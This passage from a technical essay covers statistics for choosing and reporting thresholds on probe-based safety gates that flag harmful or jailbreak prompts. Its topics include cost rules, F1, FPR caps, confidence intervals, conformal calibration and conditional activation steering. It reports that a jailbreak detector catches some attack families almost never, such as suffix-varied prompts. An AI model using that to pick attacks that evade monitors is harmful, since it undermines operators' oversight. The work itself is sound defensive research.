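| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

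When only 1% of prompts are harmful, the threshold that maximizes F1 is 0.75. F1 is 0.67 there, compared with 0.05 at the threshold that was best on the balanced test set. The threshold that maximizes Youden's index stays at 0.35. A threshold tuned for F1 on a balanced test set is therefore usually too low for traffic in which harmful prompts are rare.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) found in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if the scores are calibrated probabilities, the F1-optimal threshold is half the highest F1 that the score can reach. F1 is 2TP divided by the sum of the number of triggered prompts and the number of harmful prompts. If we lower the threshold slightly so that the gate acts on n more prompts, a share q of which are harmful, the numerator grows by 2qn and the denominator by n. F1 rises if the ratio of these increases, 2q, is larger than the current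 F1, which means q > F1/2. We should therefore keep lowering the threshold until the next prompts' probability of being harmful is half the F1 reached so far.

Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold never exceeds 0.5. Lipton and Elkan's more general theorem, which covers scores that aren't probabilities, has the same form as the cost rule, but with C_FP/C_FN replaced by the Jaccard index of the best gate, TP/(TP + FP + FN), which equals F1/(2 − F1). Under this rule, one miss therefore counts as much as (2 − F1)/F1 false alarms, where F1 is the best value the score can reach. That is 1.5 false alarms when the best F1 is 0.8, and 19 when it is 0.1.

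This is an odd way to weigh the two kinds of error, because the weights depend on the quality of the operator's probe, which has no bearing on how much an attack harms its victims. Lipton and colleagues prove that when a score carries no information, expected F1 is highest if the classifier labels everything positive. If an operator's score stopped working and a script retuned the threshold for F1, the gate would start refusing every request.

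They also show that the right decision about one example can depend on the others in the batch. An example with a probability of 0.1 should count as positive if no other example has a higher probability. But in a large batch where every other example has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the same example should count as negative. Two operators with the same probe and different calibration sets could therefore treat the same prompt differently, even if they agreed on how bad each type of error is.

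F1 has the practical advantage of not needing calibrated probabilities. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that a single threshold can reach the best possible F1 on any score that ranks examples in the order of their true probabilities. A search over thresholds on labelled prompts is therefore enough, provided the prompts have a realistic base rate or are reweighted to match one.

### A cap on the false positive rate

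With the fourth rule, the operator sets a limit α on the FPR and takes the threshold with the highest TPR within it:

maximise TPR, subject to FPR ≤ α

Lowering the threshold never reduces the TPR, so this is the lowest threshold that stays within the limit. In the nine-prompt example, a limit of zero gives a threshold of 0.75 and a TPR of 0.50. A limit of 20% gives a threshold of 0.55, and a limit of 40% gives a threshold of 0.35.

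Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, after the theory of hypothesis tests in which a researcher limits the chance of a false rejection and then looks for the most powerful test. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) describes how the approach applies to classifiers. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the most powerful test rejects when the likelihood ratio is above some constant. If the likelihood ratio rises with the score, a threshold on the score catches at least as many harmful prompts as any other rule based on that score at the same FPR. The cost rule and the cap then both give a threshold on the score and differ only in how the operator chooses it.

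The rule probably appeals for safeguards mainly because it can be applied without weighting the two kinds of error or knowing the base rate. Attackers decide how many harmful prompts arrive, so the base rate can change within a day. Ordinary traffic is nearly all harmless, so it can be used to estimate the FPR. A cap also makes the workload easy to calculate. At one million harmless requests a day, an FPR of 1% means 10,000 false alarms.

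The cap does not account for how many harmful prompts get through. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) points out that the resulting miss rate can be high, and lets the classifier leave some cases undecided so that both error rates can stay low among the rest. A gate can do the same by sending uncertain prompts to a second check. Kramár and colleagues referred about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and reached a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though with wide error bars.

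Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed minimums for sensitivity or specificity because the same minimum can correspond to very different decision thresholds, depending on the base rate. In the example with normal scores, a 1% cap implies that one miss is as bad as about 79 false alarms when one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and as bad as about 790 when one in 10,000 is. An operator who keeps the cap while attacks become rarer is implicitly treating each miss as worse relative to a false alarm. This is a good reason to check what trade-off a cap implies, but I would not give up caps where the base rate is unknown.

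A threshold with an FPR of 1% on the calibration set can also have an FPR above 1% on new prompts. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) addresses this problem.

The next table applies all four rules to the same normal scores, with 100 harmful prompts among 100,000. The last column totals the errors, counting each miss as 100 false alarms. Without a gate, this total would be 10,000.

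| Rule | Threshold | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Implied price of a miss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 1.45 | 93 | 7,350 | 999 | 8,080 |
| Minimum expected cost | 2.24 | 74 | 1,240 | 100 | 3,800 |
| FPR of at most 1% | 2.33 | 72 | 999 | 79 | 3,830 |
| Maximum F1 | 3.33 | 33 | 43 | 4.3 | 6,710 |

The 1% cap does almost as well as the cost rule here because it happens to imply a similar relative weight for the two kinds of error. A 0.1% cap would imply a weight of about 9, and the gate would catch only about 42 of the 100 harmful prompts.

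### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the TPR) at every threshold. Unlike the ROC curve, it changes with the base rate. An uninformative score has precision equal to the base rate at every threshold, so the baseline is 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.001 if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful.

People often summarise the precision-recall curve by the area under it (AUPRC). A common approximation is average precision, which is the mean of the precisions obtained by setting the threshold at each positive prompt's score in turn. In the nine-prompt example, the precision is 1 at thresholds of 0.9 and 0.8, 3/4 at 0.6 and 4/6 at 0.4. The average is 0.85, about the same as the AUROC. With 100 copies of each negative, the AUROC stays at 0.85, but average precision falls to 0.51.

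Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that this sensitivity to the base rate is an advantage when positives are rare. They simulated scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At one point on the ROC curve of a mediocre score, the classifier finds 500 of the positives, with 160 false positives in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. Precision therefore falls from about 75% to about 25%, while the ROC curve stays the same. Two of their simulated scores also both had an AUROC of 0.8, although one was much better among the highest-scoring cases, and only the precision-recall curve made this difference obvious.

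They then tested five programs that look for a certain kind of gene in a worm's genome, with 111 positives among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106. Both AUPRCs are low, so a biologist who saw only the AUROCs could easily expect far more reliable predictions than either program makes.

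Later papers often turn this into a general warning against ROC curves. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier to say that ROC curves are not recommended for imbalanced datasets. Its explanation is that a classifier that makes every possible false positive would still look good because true negatives outnumber false positives. This can't be right, since such a classifier has no true negatives and an FPR of 1.

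McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general claim that AUPRC is the better measure when one class is rare. They used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

Their main argument is that AUROC and AUPRC weight errors differently. AUROC equals 1 minus the average FPR when the threshold is set at each positive prompt's score in turn. AUPRC has a similar formula, but it divides each FPR by the share of all prompts that score above that threshold. AUPRC therefore gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking, because few prompts score that high.

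Among the nine prompts, a negative sits directly above a positive in two places, 0.7 above 0.6 and 0.5 above 0.4. Swapping either pair raises the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.90, but average precision rises by 0.063 for the higher pair and only 0.033 for the lower pair. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general, and conclude that the choice between the measures should depend on which mistakes matter in use. They recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind and for uses in which misses are especially harmful. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much more harmful than misses and fairness between groups isn't a concern.

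The reservation about fairness comes from another of their results. If positives are much rarer in one group than in another, the correction that raises AUPRC most will tend to be in the group with more positives. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting changes by AUPRC improved the ranking mainly in the 5% group, and in a more realistic version of the simulation it made the ranking in the 1% group worse. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar base rates and clearer where the rates differed more. For a gate, the groups could be topics. If hacking requests are more common than requests about pathogens, a team that chose between probes by AUPRC might favour the one that does better on hacking over one that does better on pathogens.

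McDermott and colleagues are right that a rare class doesn't by itself make AUPRC the better measure. But their claim that class imbalance isn't the key factor needs qualifying, because rarer positives raise the best threshold towards the scores that AUPRC emphasises. For given costs, the cost rule requires a likelihood ratio proportional to (1 − π)/π. Even when a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, the best gate in the example has an FPR of about 1%. Their advice to use AUROC when misses are costly would be poor there, because most of the AUROC comes from FPRs at which nobody would run the gate.

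The areas under both curves average over thresholds, so an operator choosing one threshold needs neither. Saito and Rehmsmeier point out that each point on an ROC curve corresponds to a point on the precision-recall curve, so the two curves contain the same information when the base rate is known. Precision-recall curves make it easier to see how many triggers will be false, but one drawn at a test set's base rate of 50% would be at least as misleading as an ROC curve. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) finds it surprising that many still recommend precision-recall curves over ROC curves. It draws a separate curve for each of several base rates, which suits gates because their operators seldom know the base rate exactly.

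### Net benefit

Doctors face the same problem when they have to decide which patients need a biopsy. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis for such cases in 2006. Its central quantity is the net benefit, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* defines in a form equivalent to

net benefit = π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR × w

where w is the cost of a false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of catching a positive. For a gate this is C_FP/C_FN. The result is in units of harmful prompts caught, after subtracting a penalty for false alarms. Never acting has a net benefit of zero.

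The gate with a threshold of 2.24 catches 74 harmful prompts per 100,000 and raises 1,240 false alarms. If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, those false alarms count as 12.4 harmful prompts, so the net benefit is about 62 per 100,000. The F1 threshold gives 33, Youden's threshold gives 19, and acting on every prompt gives −899. Net benefit ranks these options in the same order as expected cost, but it makes them easier to compare with doing nothing, which has a net benefit of zero.

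A decision curve plots net benefit against the number of false alarms considered as bad as one miss, which is useful when people disagree about that number. If a miss is only as bad as ten false alarms, the 1,240 false alarms at a threshold of 2.24 count as 124 harmful prompts, and the gate has a net benefit of −50 per 100,000. Having no gate would be better, although a threshold of 3.04 on the same score would still have a net benefit of about 33. The threshold of 2.24 breaks even when a miss is as bad as about 17 false alarms.

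Van Calster and colleagues recommend that medical studies report a decision curve showing net benefit, the AUROC, a calibration plot and the distribution of scores in each class. The same set would suit studies of gates, provided they use a realistic base rate. Scores that aren't probabilities would have to be converted to probabilities before making the calibration plot.

### Who should set the costs?

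None of these formulas shows how many harmless requests are worth refusing to stop one harmful request. Van Calster and colleagues write that medical considerations, not statistical ones, should determine the threshold. For a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, experts often recommend advanced surgery at a probability of 10% or more, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Specialist clinicians from different countries named thresholds from 5% to 40% for the same operation. The maximum number of unnecessary operations they would accept for each necessary one therefore ranged from 19 down to 1.5, a more than 12-fold difference.

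Disagreement is likely to be wider for gates than in medicine, where the same patient bears the consequences of either error and can take part in the decision. A gate's two errors usually harm different people. The operator who sets the threshold is affected only indirectly by either error, and may hear complaints from refused users sooner than reports of harm. The engineer who fits the probe is also poorly placed to choose the threshold alone, but effectively does so when a script maximises F1 or Youden's index by default.

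It would be better for the people responsible for the product's safety policy to set a range of weights for misses relative to false alarms, with advice from specialists in the kind of harm and evidence about how refusals affect users. The engineers could then report the threshold and the expected numbers of false alarms and misses at each end of the range. The weights should differ between kinds of harm, since missing a request for help with a nerve agent is more serious than missing a request for a phishing email. They should also differ between actions, since a refusal burdens the user more than an escalation.

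For harmful prompts, a rough indication of which error is worse is often not enough to choose a threshold, although Smits suggests it is enough when it's hard to determine exactly how bad each error is. Someone who considers a miss as bad as 10 false alarms and someone who considers it as bad as 1,000 agree that a miss is worse. But in the example, the first would choose a gate that catches 45% of harmful prompts with an FPR of 0.12%, and the second would choose one that catches 93% with an FPR of 7.4%. People who can't say how many false alarms are as bad as a miss may find it easier to choose between gates described by these two rates, and the number can then be roughly inferred from their choice.

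## How accurately are a gate's error rates known?

Researchers estimate a gate's FPR by counting errors on harmless prompts and its FNR by counting errors on harmful prompts. The number of prompts of each kind limits the accuracy of the corresponding estimate, so adding 10,000 harmful prompts to a test doesn't make the FPR estimate more accurate.

In the nine-prompt example, a gate with a threshold of 0.55 triggers on one of the five harmless prompts, so the estimated FPR is 20%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 62%. If we repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval the same way each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

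### Intervals for the two rates

If each of n harmless prompts triggers the gate independently with the same probability, the number of false positives follows a binomial distribution. The usual textbook interval treats the observed rate p̂ as normally distributed:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The normal interval works badly for low rates. If no prompt triggers the gate, p̂ is zero and the interval contains only zero. With a true FPR of 1%, that happens in 37% of samples of 100 prompts, so the interval contains the true FPR at most 63% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, but only because most of those rates were far from 0 and 1.

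The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p itself. Solving for p gives, with z = 1.96,

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a gate whose threshold was fixed beforehand triggers on eight of Llorente-Saguer's 750 harmless prompts, the Wilson interval for its FPR runs from 0.5% to 2.1%, with the upper end about four times the lower.

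The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution directly and gives nearly the same range here. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. An operator who must not understate the FPR may still prefer the exact interval, since it contains the true rate at least as often as its nominal confidence level.

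When a test sample contains no errors, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the true error rate. If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n harmless prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A gate that triggers on none of 300 harmless prompts could therefore still have an FPR of nearly 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.05%, the share of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' system refuses, an operator would need about 6,000 harmless prompts without a false positive. The rule also applies to misses, so a gate that catches all of 30 harmful prompts may still miss about one in ten.

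### How many prompts a test needs

To measure a rate p to within a margin h, we can solve the normal formula for n:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h²

Estimating an FPR of 1% to within half a percentage point takes 3.84 × 0.0099/0.000025, or about 1,500 harmless prompts. The normal formula is good enough for planning, but the Wilson interval is better for reporting the result.

| Rate to measure | Margin | Prompts needed |
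|---|---|---|
| FPR of 5% | ±1 point | 1,800 harmless |
| FPR of 1% | ±0.5 points | 1,500 harmless |
| FPR of 0.1% | ±0.05 points | 15,000 harmless |
| FPR of 0.05% | ±0.025 points | 31,000 harmless |
| FNR of 20% | ±5 points | 250 harmful |

In the rows for 1%, 0.1% and 0.05%, the margin is half the rate, and each test would produce about 15 false positives. The number of errors determines the relative precision, so measuring a low rate requires a large sample. Harmless prompts are usually much easier to collect than harmful ones, and operators can tolerate a rougher estimate of the FNR, which makes this requirement less burdensome.

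### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

An operator who caps the FPR, as in the previous section, also has to set the threshold from a sample, so the FPR on new prompts may exceed the cap. Suppose the operator has 1,000 harmless calibration prompts and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores, so that ten prompts score above it. The FPR on these prompts is 1% by construction, but the FPR on new prompts will exceed 1% slightly more than half the time.

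Let q be the score that exactly 1% of all harmless prompts exceed. The FPR is above 1% if the threshold falls below q, which happens when ten or fewer of the 1,000 calibration prompts exceed q. On average ten exceed it, so the chance of ten or fewer is about 58%.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Xin Tong, Yang Feng and Jingyi Jessica Li simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples each and chose a threshold on each to give a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Averaging the FPR over five subsets of the data (cross-validation) did not help.

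Their solution is to leave fewer calibration prompts above the threshold. If m of n prompts score above it, the same reasoning gives

P(FPR > α) = Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to m

where α is the limit on the FPR and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts out of n. The operator picks the largest m that keeps this probability at or below a chosen level, such as 5%. Statisticians call the sorted scores order statistics, so this is an order-statistic threshold. The formula is exact for scores without ties and errs on the safe side otherwise.

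The strictest choice is m = 0, which puts the threshold at the highest harmless score. The probability that the true error rate on harmless prompts exceeds the limit α is then (1 − α)ⁿ, where n is the number of harmless prompts sampled. For a limit of 1%, this probability falls below 5% only with at least 299 prompts, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495. With fewer, no threshold taken from the harmless scores gives 95% confidence that the error rate is within the limit. A limit of 5% needs 59 prompts, and a limit of 0.05% needs 5,990.

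Keeping the FPR below 1% with 95% confidence lowers the TPR somewhat. The next table shows thresholds that meet this requirement. Its last column uses the normal model with equal spreads and an AUROC of 0.98, which gives a TPR of 0.72 at exactly 1% FPR.

| Harmless calibration prompts | Prompts allowed above the threshold | Average true FPR | TPR at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 0.58 |
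| 750 | 2 | 0.40% | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 0.63 |
| 2,000 | 12 | 0.65% | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 0.70 |

Using more calibration prompts therefore improves the gate without changing the score. Going from 299 to 10,000 prompts raises the TPR by 12 percentage points, more than many improvements to a probe would.

### The conformal version

Conformal prediction offers a weaker guarantee that costs less detection. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to classifiers for phishing and spam emails. For a new email with score s, they calculate

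p = (1 + number of legitimate calibration emails that score at least s) / (n + 1)

and act if p is at most α. If the new email is legitimate, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that p is at most α is no more than α. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which uses the same idea to predict failures of robots, adds that this chance falls short of α by less than 1/(n + 1).

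With 1,000 harmless prompts and α = 1%, the conformal rule leaves nine prompts above the threshold, compared with four under the order-statistic rule. Its true FPR averages just under 1% across all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but is above 1% for about 46% of them. The conformal rule can also run on as few as 99 prompts, in which case the true FPR is above 1% for 37% of calibration sets.

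The order-statistic rule suits an operator who calibrates once and keeps the threshold for months, because an unlucky calibration sample would affect every user for that whole time. The conformal rule is reasonable for an operator who recalibrates often on fresh prompts, because the effects of lucky and unlucky samples average out.

Bista and colleagues measured how much the FPR varies between calibration sets for a fine-tuned model with a target FPR of 1%. With 100 legitimate emails per set, the FPR averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to 0.3 points with 500 emails and 0.2 with 1,000, and they recommend using at least 1,000. They drew all the sets from the same 2,000 emails, so the larger sets overlap heavily and probably vary less than independent sets would.

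Tied scores can cause larger errors than sampling. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing, it gave only 11 different values. A threshold tuned for an FPR of 1% on validation emails had an FPR of 4.0% on test emails. Many emails probably shared the score at the threshold, so the gate had to act on all of them or none. Chance can hardly explain the difference, since the validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails. The conformal rule, which counts tied scores against acting, reduced the FPR to 0.8% and recall from 0.938 to 0.875. For GPT-4o, the rule reduced recall to 0.564, and Bista and colleagues say they would reject that scorer for a 1% limit.

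Neither rule guarantees anything about misses. Learn-then-Test, a related method that the robot study also uses, limits both the FPR and the share of failures caught too late. If no threshold passes, it returns none, so an operator would at least know that the score isn't good enough.

All these guarantees assume that the calibration prompts and the new harmless prompts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from the same traffic, which Tong, Feng and Li assume, satisfy this. The operator also has to fix the score before looking at the calibration prompts. If traffic changes afterwards, the guarantees no longer hold.

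### Uncertainty in the AUROC

The AUROC uses every pair of prompts, but the pairs are not independent, because each prompt appears in many of them. Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error of an AUROC of A takes this into account:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊ × n₋)

Here Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore the same negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one positive outscores two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximate them by Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), so you can apply the formula to a published AUROC without having the scores.

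With 100 prompts in each class and an AUROC of 0.98, Q₁ is 0.9608, Q₂ is 0.9701 and the standard error is 0.010. The 95% interval runs from 0.96 to almost 1. Under the normal model with equal spreads, this corresponds to a TPR of 56% to nearly 100% at 1% FPR, so a test of this size can't show whether the gate would miss almost half of harmful prompts or almost none.

DeLong's method, which Elizabeth DeLong and two colleagues published in 1988, uses the scores themselves. It first calculates for each positive the share of negatives that it outscores. In the nine-prompt example, these shares are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.6. For each negative, it calculates the share of positives that outscore it (0.5, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1). Both lists average 0.85, the AUROC. The squared standard error is the variance of the first list divided by 4 plus the variance of the second divided by 5:

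0.0367/4 + 0.05/5 = 0.0192

The standard error is therefore 0.14, which Hanley and McNeil's formula also gives. The 95% interval would extend above 1, so nine prompts are far too few for the normal approximation.

The method is most useful for comparing two scores on the same prompts. DeLong's test subtracts one score's shares from the other's, prompt by prompt, and uses these differences to calculate the standard error of the difference in AUROC. Prompts that are difficult for one probe are usually difficult for another, so much of the random error cancels out. Suppose two AUROCs differ by 0.015, each has a standard error of 0.010, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.010² × 0.2) = 0.0063, so the difference is 2.4 standard errors and statistically significant. If the two AUROCs were treated as independent, the standard error would be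 0.014 and the difference would not be significant.

The bootstrap needs no formula for the interval, so it also works for the TPR at 1% FPR. A program draws new samples from the test prompts with replacement, recalculates the measure each time, and takes the central 95% of the results as the interval. Llorente-Saguer used 1,000 resamples for each model. For the optimised direction on the Qwen2.5 variant without refusal, the AUROC is 0.981 (95% interval 0.975 to 0.986) and the TPR at 1% FPR is 0.718 (0.455 to 0.840).

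With 670 harmful prompts and a fixed threshold, a binomial interval for that TPR would be only 0.68 to 0.75. Most of the uncertainty comes from the threshold, which changes whenever a resample repeats or omits some of the highest-scoring harmless prompts. Treating the threshold as fixed therefore makes an interval for a TPR at a fixed FPR much too narrow.

The bootstrap fails when the classes separate perfectly. If every harmful test prompt outscores every harmless one, the same is true in every resample, so the interval is a single point at 1. The Hanley-McNeil and DeLong standard errors are also zero. The rule of three gives a rough lower limit, which is about 0.94 for 50 prompts in each class. The prompts can be matched into 50 independent pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless prompt. If the true AUROC is A, the chance that the harmful prompt scores higher in all 50 pairs is A⁵⁰,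 which is below 5% for any A under 0.94.

The bootstrap can be unreliable on small samples even when the scores don't separate the two classes perfectly. A resample can't contain a harmless prompt that scores higher than every harmless prompt in the test set, so the bootstrap tends to understate how high the threshold may have to be. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals for simple proportions also contained the true rate less often than they should.

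### Choosing and reporting on the same prompts

These intervals don't account for choices a researcher makes after seeing the test results. Suppose 20 candidate directions all have a true TPR of 0.80, and a researcher measures each on 100 harmful prompts. The standard error is 0.04, and if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically have a measured TPR of about 0.87. Directions tested on the same prompts have correlated errors, so the inflation would be smaller. Choosing the layer or the threshold on the test prompts inflates the results in the same way.

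Random seeds can be another such choice. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, a jailbreak detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. Its public release sets one seed for each of four models, and the seed determines the reference prompts, the sample of attacks and a random part of the detector. They ran MTK with 50 seeds, and the released seed had the highest mean AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. On Mistral-7B, at a nominal 5% FPR, the detector caught every prompt in one family of attacks with the released seed, but its median detection rate over the 50 seeds was 30%.

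Tehabsim and colleagues do not speculate about how the developers chose the seeds. Whatever the reason, another user should expect lower figures. The safest remedy is to make every choice on separate data and run the final test once. If there are too few prompts for that, the researcher can repeat the whole procedure, choices included, on different splits of the data and report the spread of the results.

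### Near-duplicate prompts

Test sets often contain many versions of the same prompt, and each version adds less information than a new prompt would. Suppose 1,000 harmless prompts consist of 100 groups of ten paraphrases, and the gate triggers only on the ten prompts in one group. The FPR is 1%, and the Wilson interval for 10 out of 1,000 is 0.5% to 1.8%. But there are only 100 independent cases, and the gate got one wrong, which gives an interval of 0.2% to 5.4%.

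Most groups are less extreme, with some paraphrases triggering the gate and others not. Bowyer and colleagues describe a clustered standard error for such data:

SE² = p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1/n²) × Σ (yᵢ − p̂)(yⱼ − p̂)

where y is 1 if the prompt triggers the gate and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts in the same group. If prompts in a group tend to behave alike, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In the example, it rises from 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. Their simulations show that even these corrected intervals are too narrow when the dataset is small. For the bootstrap, the equivalent correction is to resample whole groups.

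One of the attack families in MTK's release consists of 500 prompts that all contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in the string of characters added at the end. On Llama-3-8B, the detector caught 0.2% of them at a nominal 5% FPR. An interval that treated the prompts as independent would run from 0.04% to 1.1%, but it would give very little information about other requests. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 attacks of the same kind around different requests. The detector caught 0.7% of these, so the result for the single request had not been misleading, though the new test was needed to establish that.

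### Wrong labels

A few wrong labels can distort a low FPR much more than they distort the FNR. If a share ε of the "harmless" test prompts is actually harmful, then

measured FPR = (1 − ε) × FPR + ε × TPR

Wrong labels can distort a gate's measured FPR much more than its measured TPR. Suppose the true FPR is 0.1% and the true TPR is 0.80. If 1% of the prompts labelled harmless are actually harmful, the measured FPR is about 0.9%, nine times the true value, because most of the apparent false alarms are harmful prompts that the gate caught correctly. If 5% of the prompts labelled harmful are actually harmless, the measured TPR is 0.76.

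Harmful prompts mislabeled as harmless in the calibration set also push the threshold up. In the normal example with an AUROC of 0.98, if 1% of the prompts labeled harmless were actually harmful, the threshold for a 1% FPR would rise from 2.33 to 2.65. The true FPR would then be only 0.4%, and the TPR would drop from 0.72 to 0.60.

The labels that matter most to check are those of the supposedly harmless prompts that trigger the gate. A good gate has few of these, so a person can read them all. That person should see them mixed with other prompts and without their scores. Otherwise, a developer who wants a low FPR might relabel every borderline prompt as harmful.

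Labels can also be wrong about what counts as harm. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful under the HarmBench criteria. By a stricter standard, only three gave help that someone could act on. They therefore treat their TPR as the share of attack prompts detected rather than the share of harmful answers prevented.

### Error rates by category

An overall TPR depends on how many prompts of each kind the test contains. On Llama-3-8B, MTK's mean TPR over 12 attack families was 74% at a nominal 5% FPR, but MTK caught 96% of one family and 0.2% of another. An attacker who finds the second family can use it every time, so the mean overstates how often MTK would catch that attacker.

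The figures for single categories are also less certain. One family has only 19 prompts, and the detector caught 14 of them on Llama-2-7B, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 51% to 88% for the TPR. With 12 independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true rate is 46%, so some of the difference between the worst category and the others is probably due to chance.

A small error in the threshold can greatly change the share of prompts caught in a family whose scores lie close together. In one such family on Llama-2, the detector caught 11% of prompts at a measured FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Both FPRs come from 500 harmless prompts, and the Wilson interval for the first is 3.7% to 7.7%. A test of this size therefore can't establish how much of this family a gate with a true FPR of 5% would catch. For such families, the TPR over a range of thresholds is more informative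 than the TPR at a single threshold.

### What a report should state

Tehabsim and colleagues ask for the source of the calibration prompts, the FPR on realistic traffic, the TPR for each attack family at a stated FPR, and results for several sets of reference prompts. Together with the problems above, this suggests a longer list:

- the number and sources of the harmless and harmful test prompts, and how many independent groups they form
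- the data used to choose the layer, pooling rule, direction and threshold, and how many alternatives the researchers tried
- the threshold itself, the rule that set it, the number of calibration prompts, and whether any guarantee covers this one threshold or only an average
- false positives and misses as counts as well as rates, with Wilson or exact intervals, on prompts that played no part in setting the threshold
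- the AUROC with its interval and, for comparisons on the same prompts, the interval for the difference
- the TPR at a stated FPR, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the threshold
- both error rates for each category, with the number of prompts in each
- who or what labelled the prompts, and how many apparent false positives turned out to be wrong labels
- the spread of results over random seeds and over different samples of fitting or reference prompts

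## How do conditional steering methods set their gates?

Conditional steering uses a gate so that a steering vector changes the model's behaviour only on some prompts. Without a gate, adding a refusal vector makes a model refuse almost everything, including a request to name two countries that use the euro. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach as Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which is the usual baseline for later methods.

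CAST uses two kinds of vector. The behaviour vector v pushes the model towards refusing, and the condition vector c decides whether to push. If h is the activation vector at a layer, the rule is

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) × α × v

where proj_c h is the projection of h onto c, sim is the cosine similarity, and α is the strength. The step function f is 1 if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. CAST checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the gate fires, CAST adds v at every token of the answer, usually at later layers than the one it checked.

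### The condition vector

For the harmful condition, Lee and colleagues had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories, and matched each with a random instruction from Alpaca. They averaged the activations over all tokens in each prompt, subtracted the mean and ran a principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. They used the first principal component as the condition vector.

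PCA ignores the labels, so this direction separates the classes only if the difference between them is the main source of variation. Suppose the class averages are 3 apart along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Another direction, unrelated to harm, has a standard deviation of 3. The mean-difference direction has an AUROC of 0.98, but the total variance along it is 1 + 3²/4 = 3.25, compared with 9 along the other, so PCA picks the direction unrelated to harm. Using the mean difference avoids this problem. CAST's search over layers reduces it, because a layer with a useless condition vector will score badly.

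### A similarity without a sign

The projection of h onto c is kc, where k = (c · h)/(c · c). Its cosine similarity with h is

sim = k(c · h) / (|k| |c| |h|) = |c · h| / (|c| |h|)

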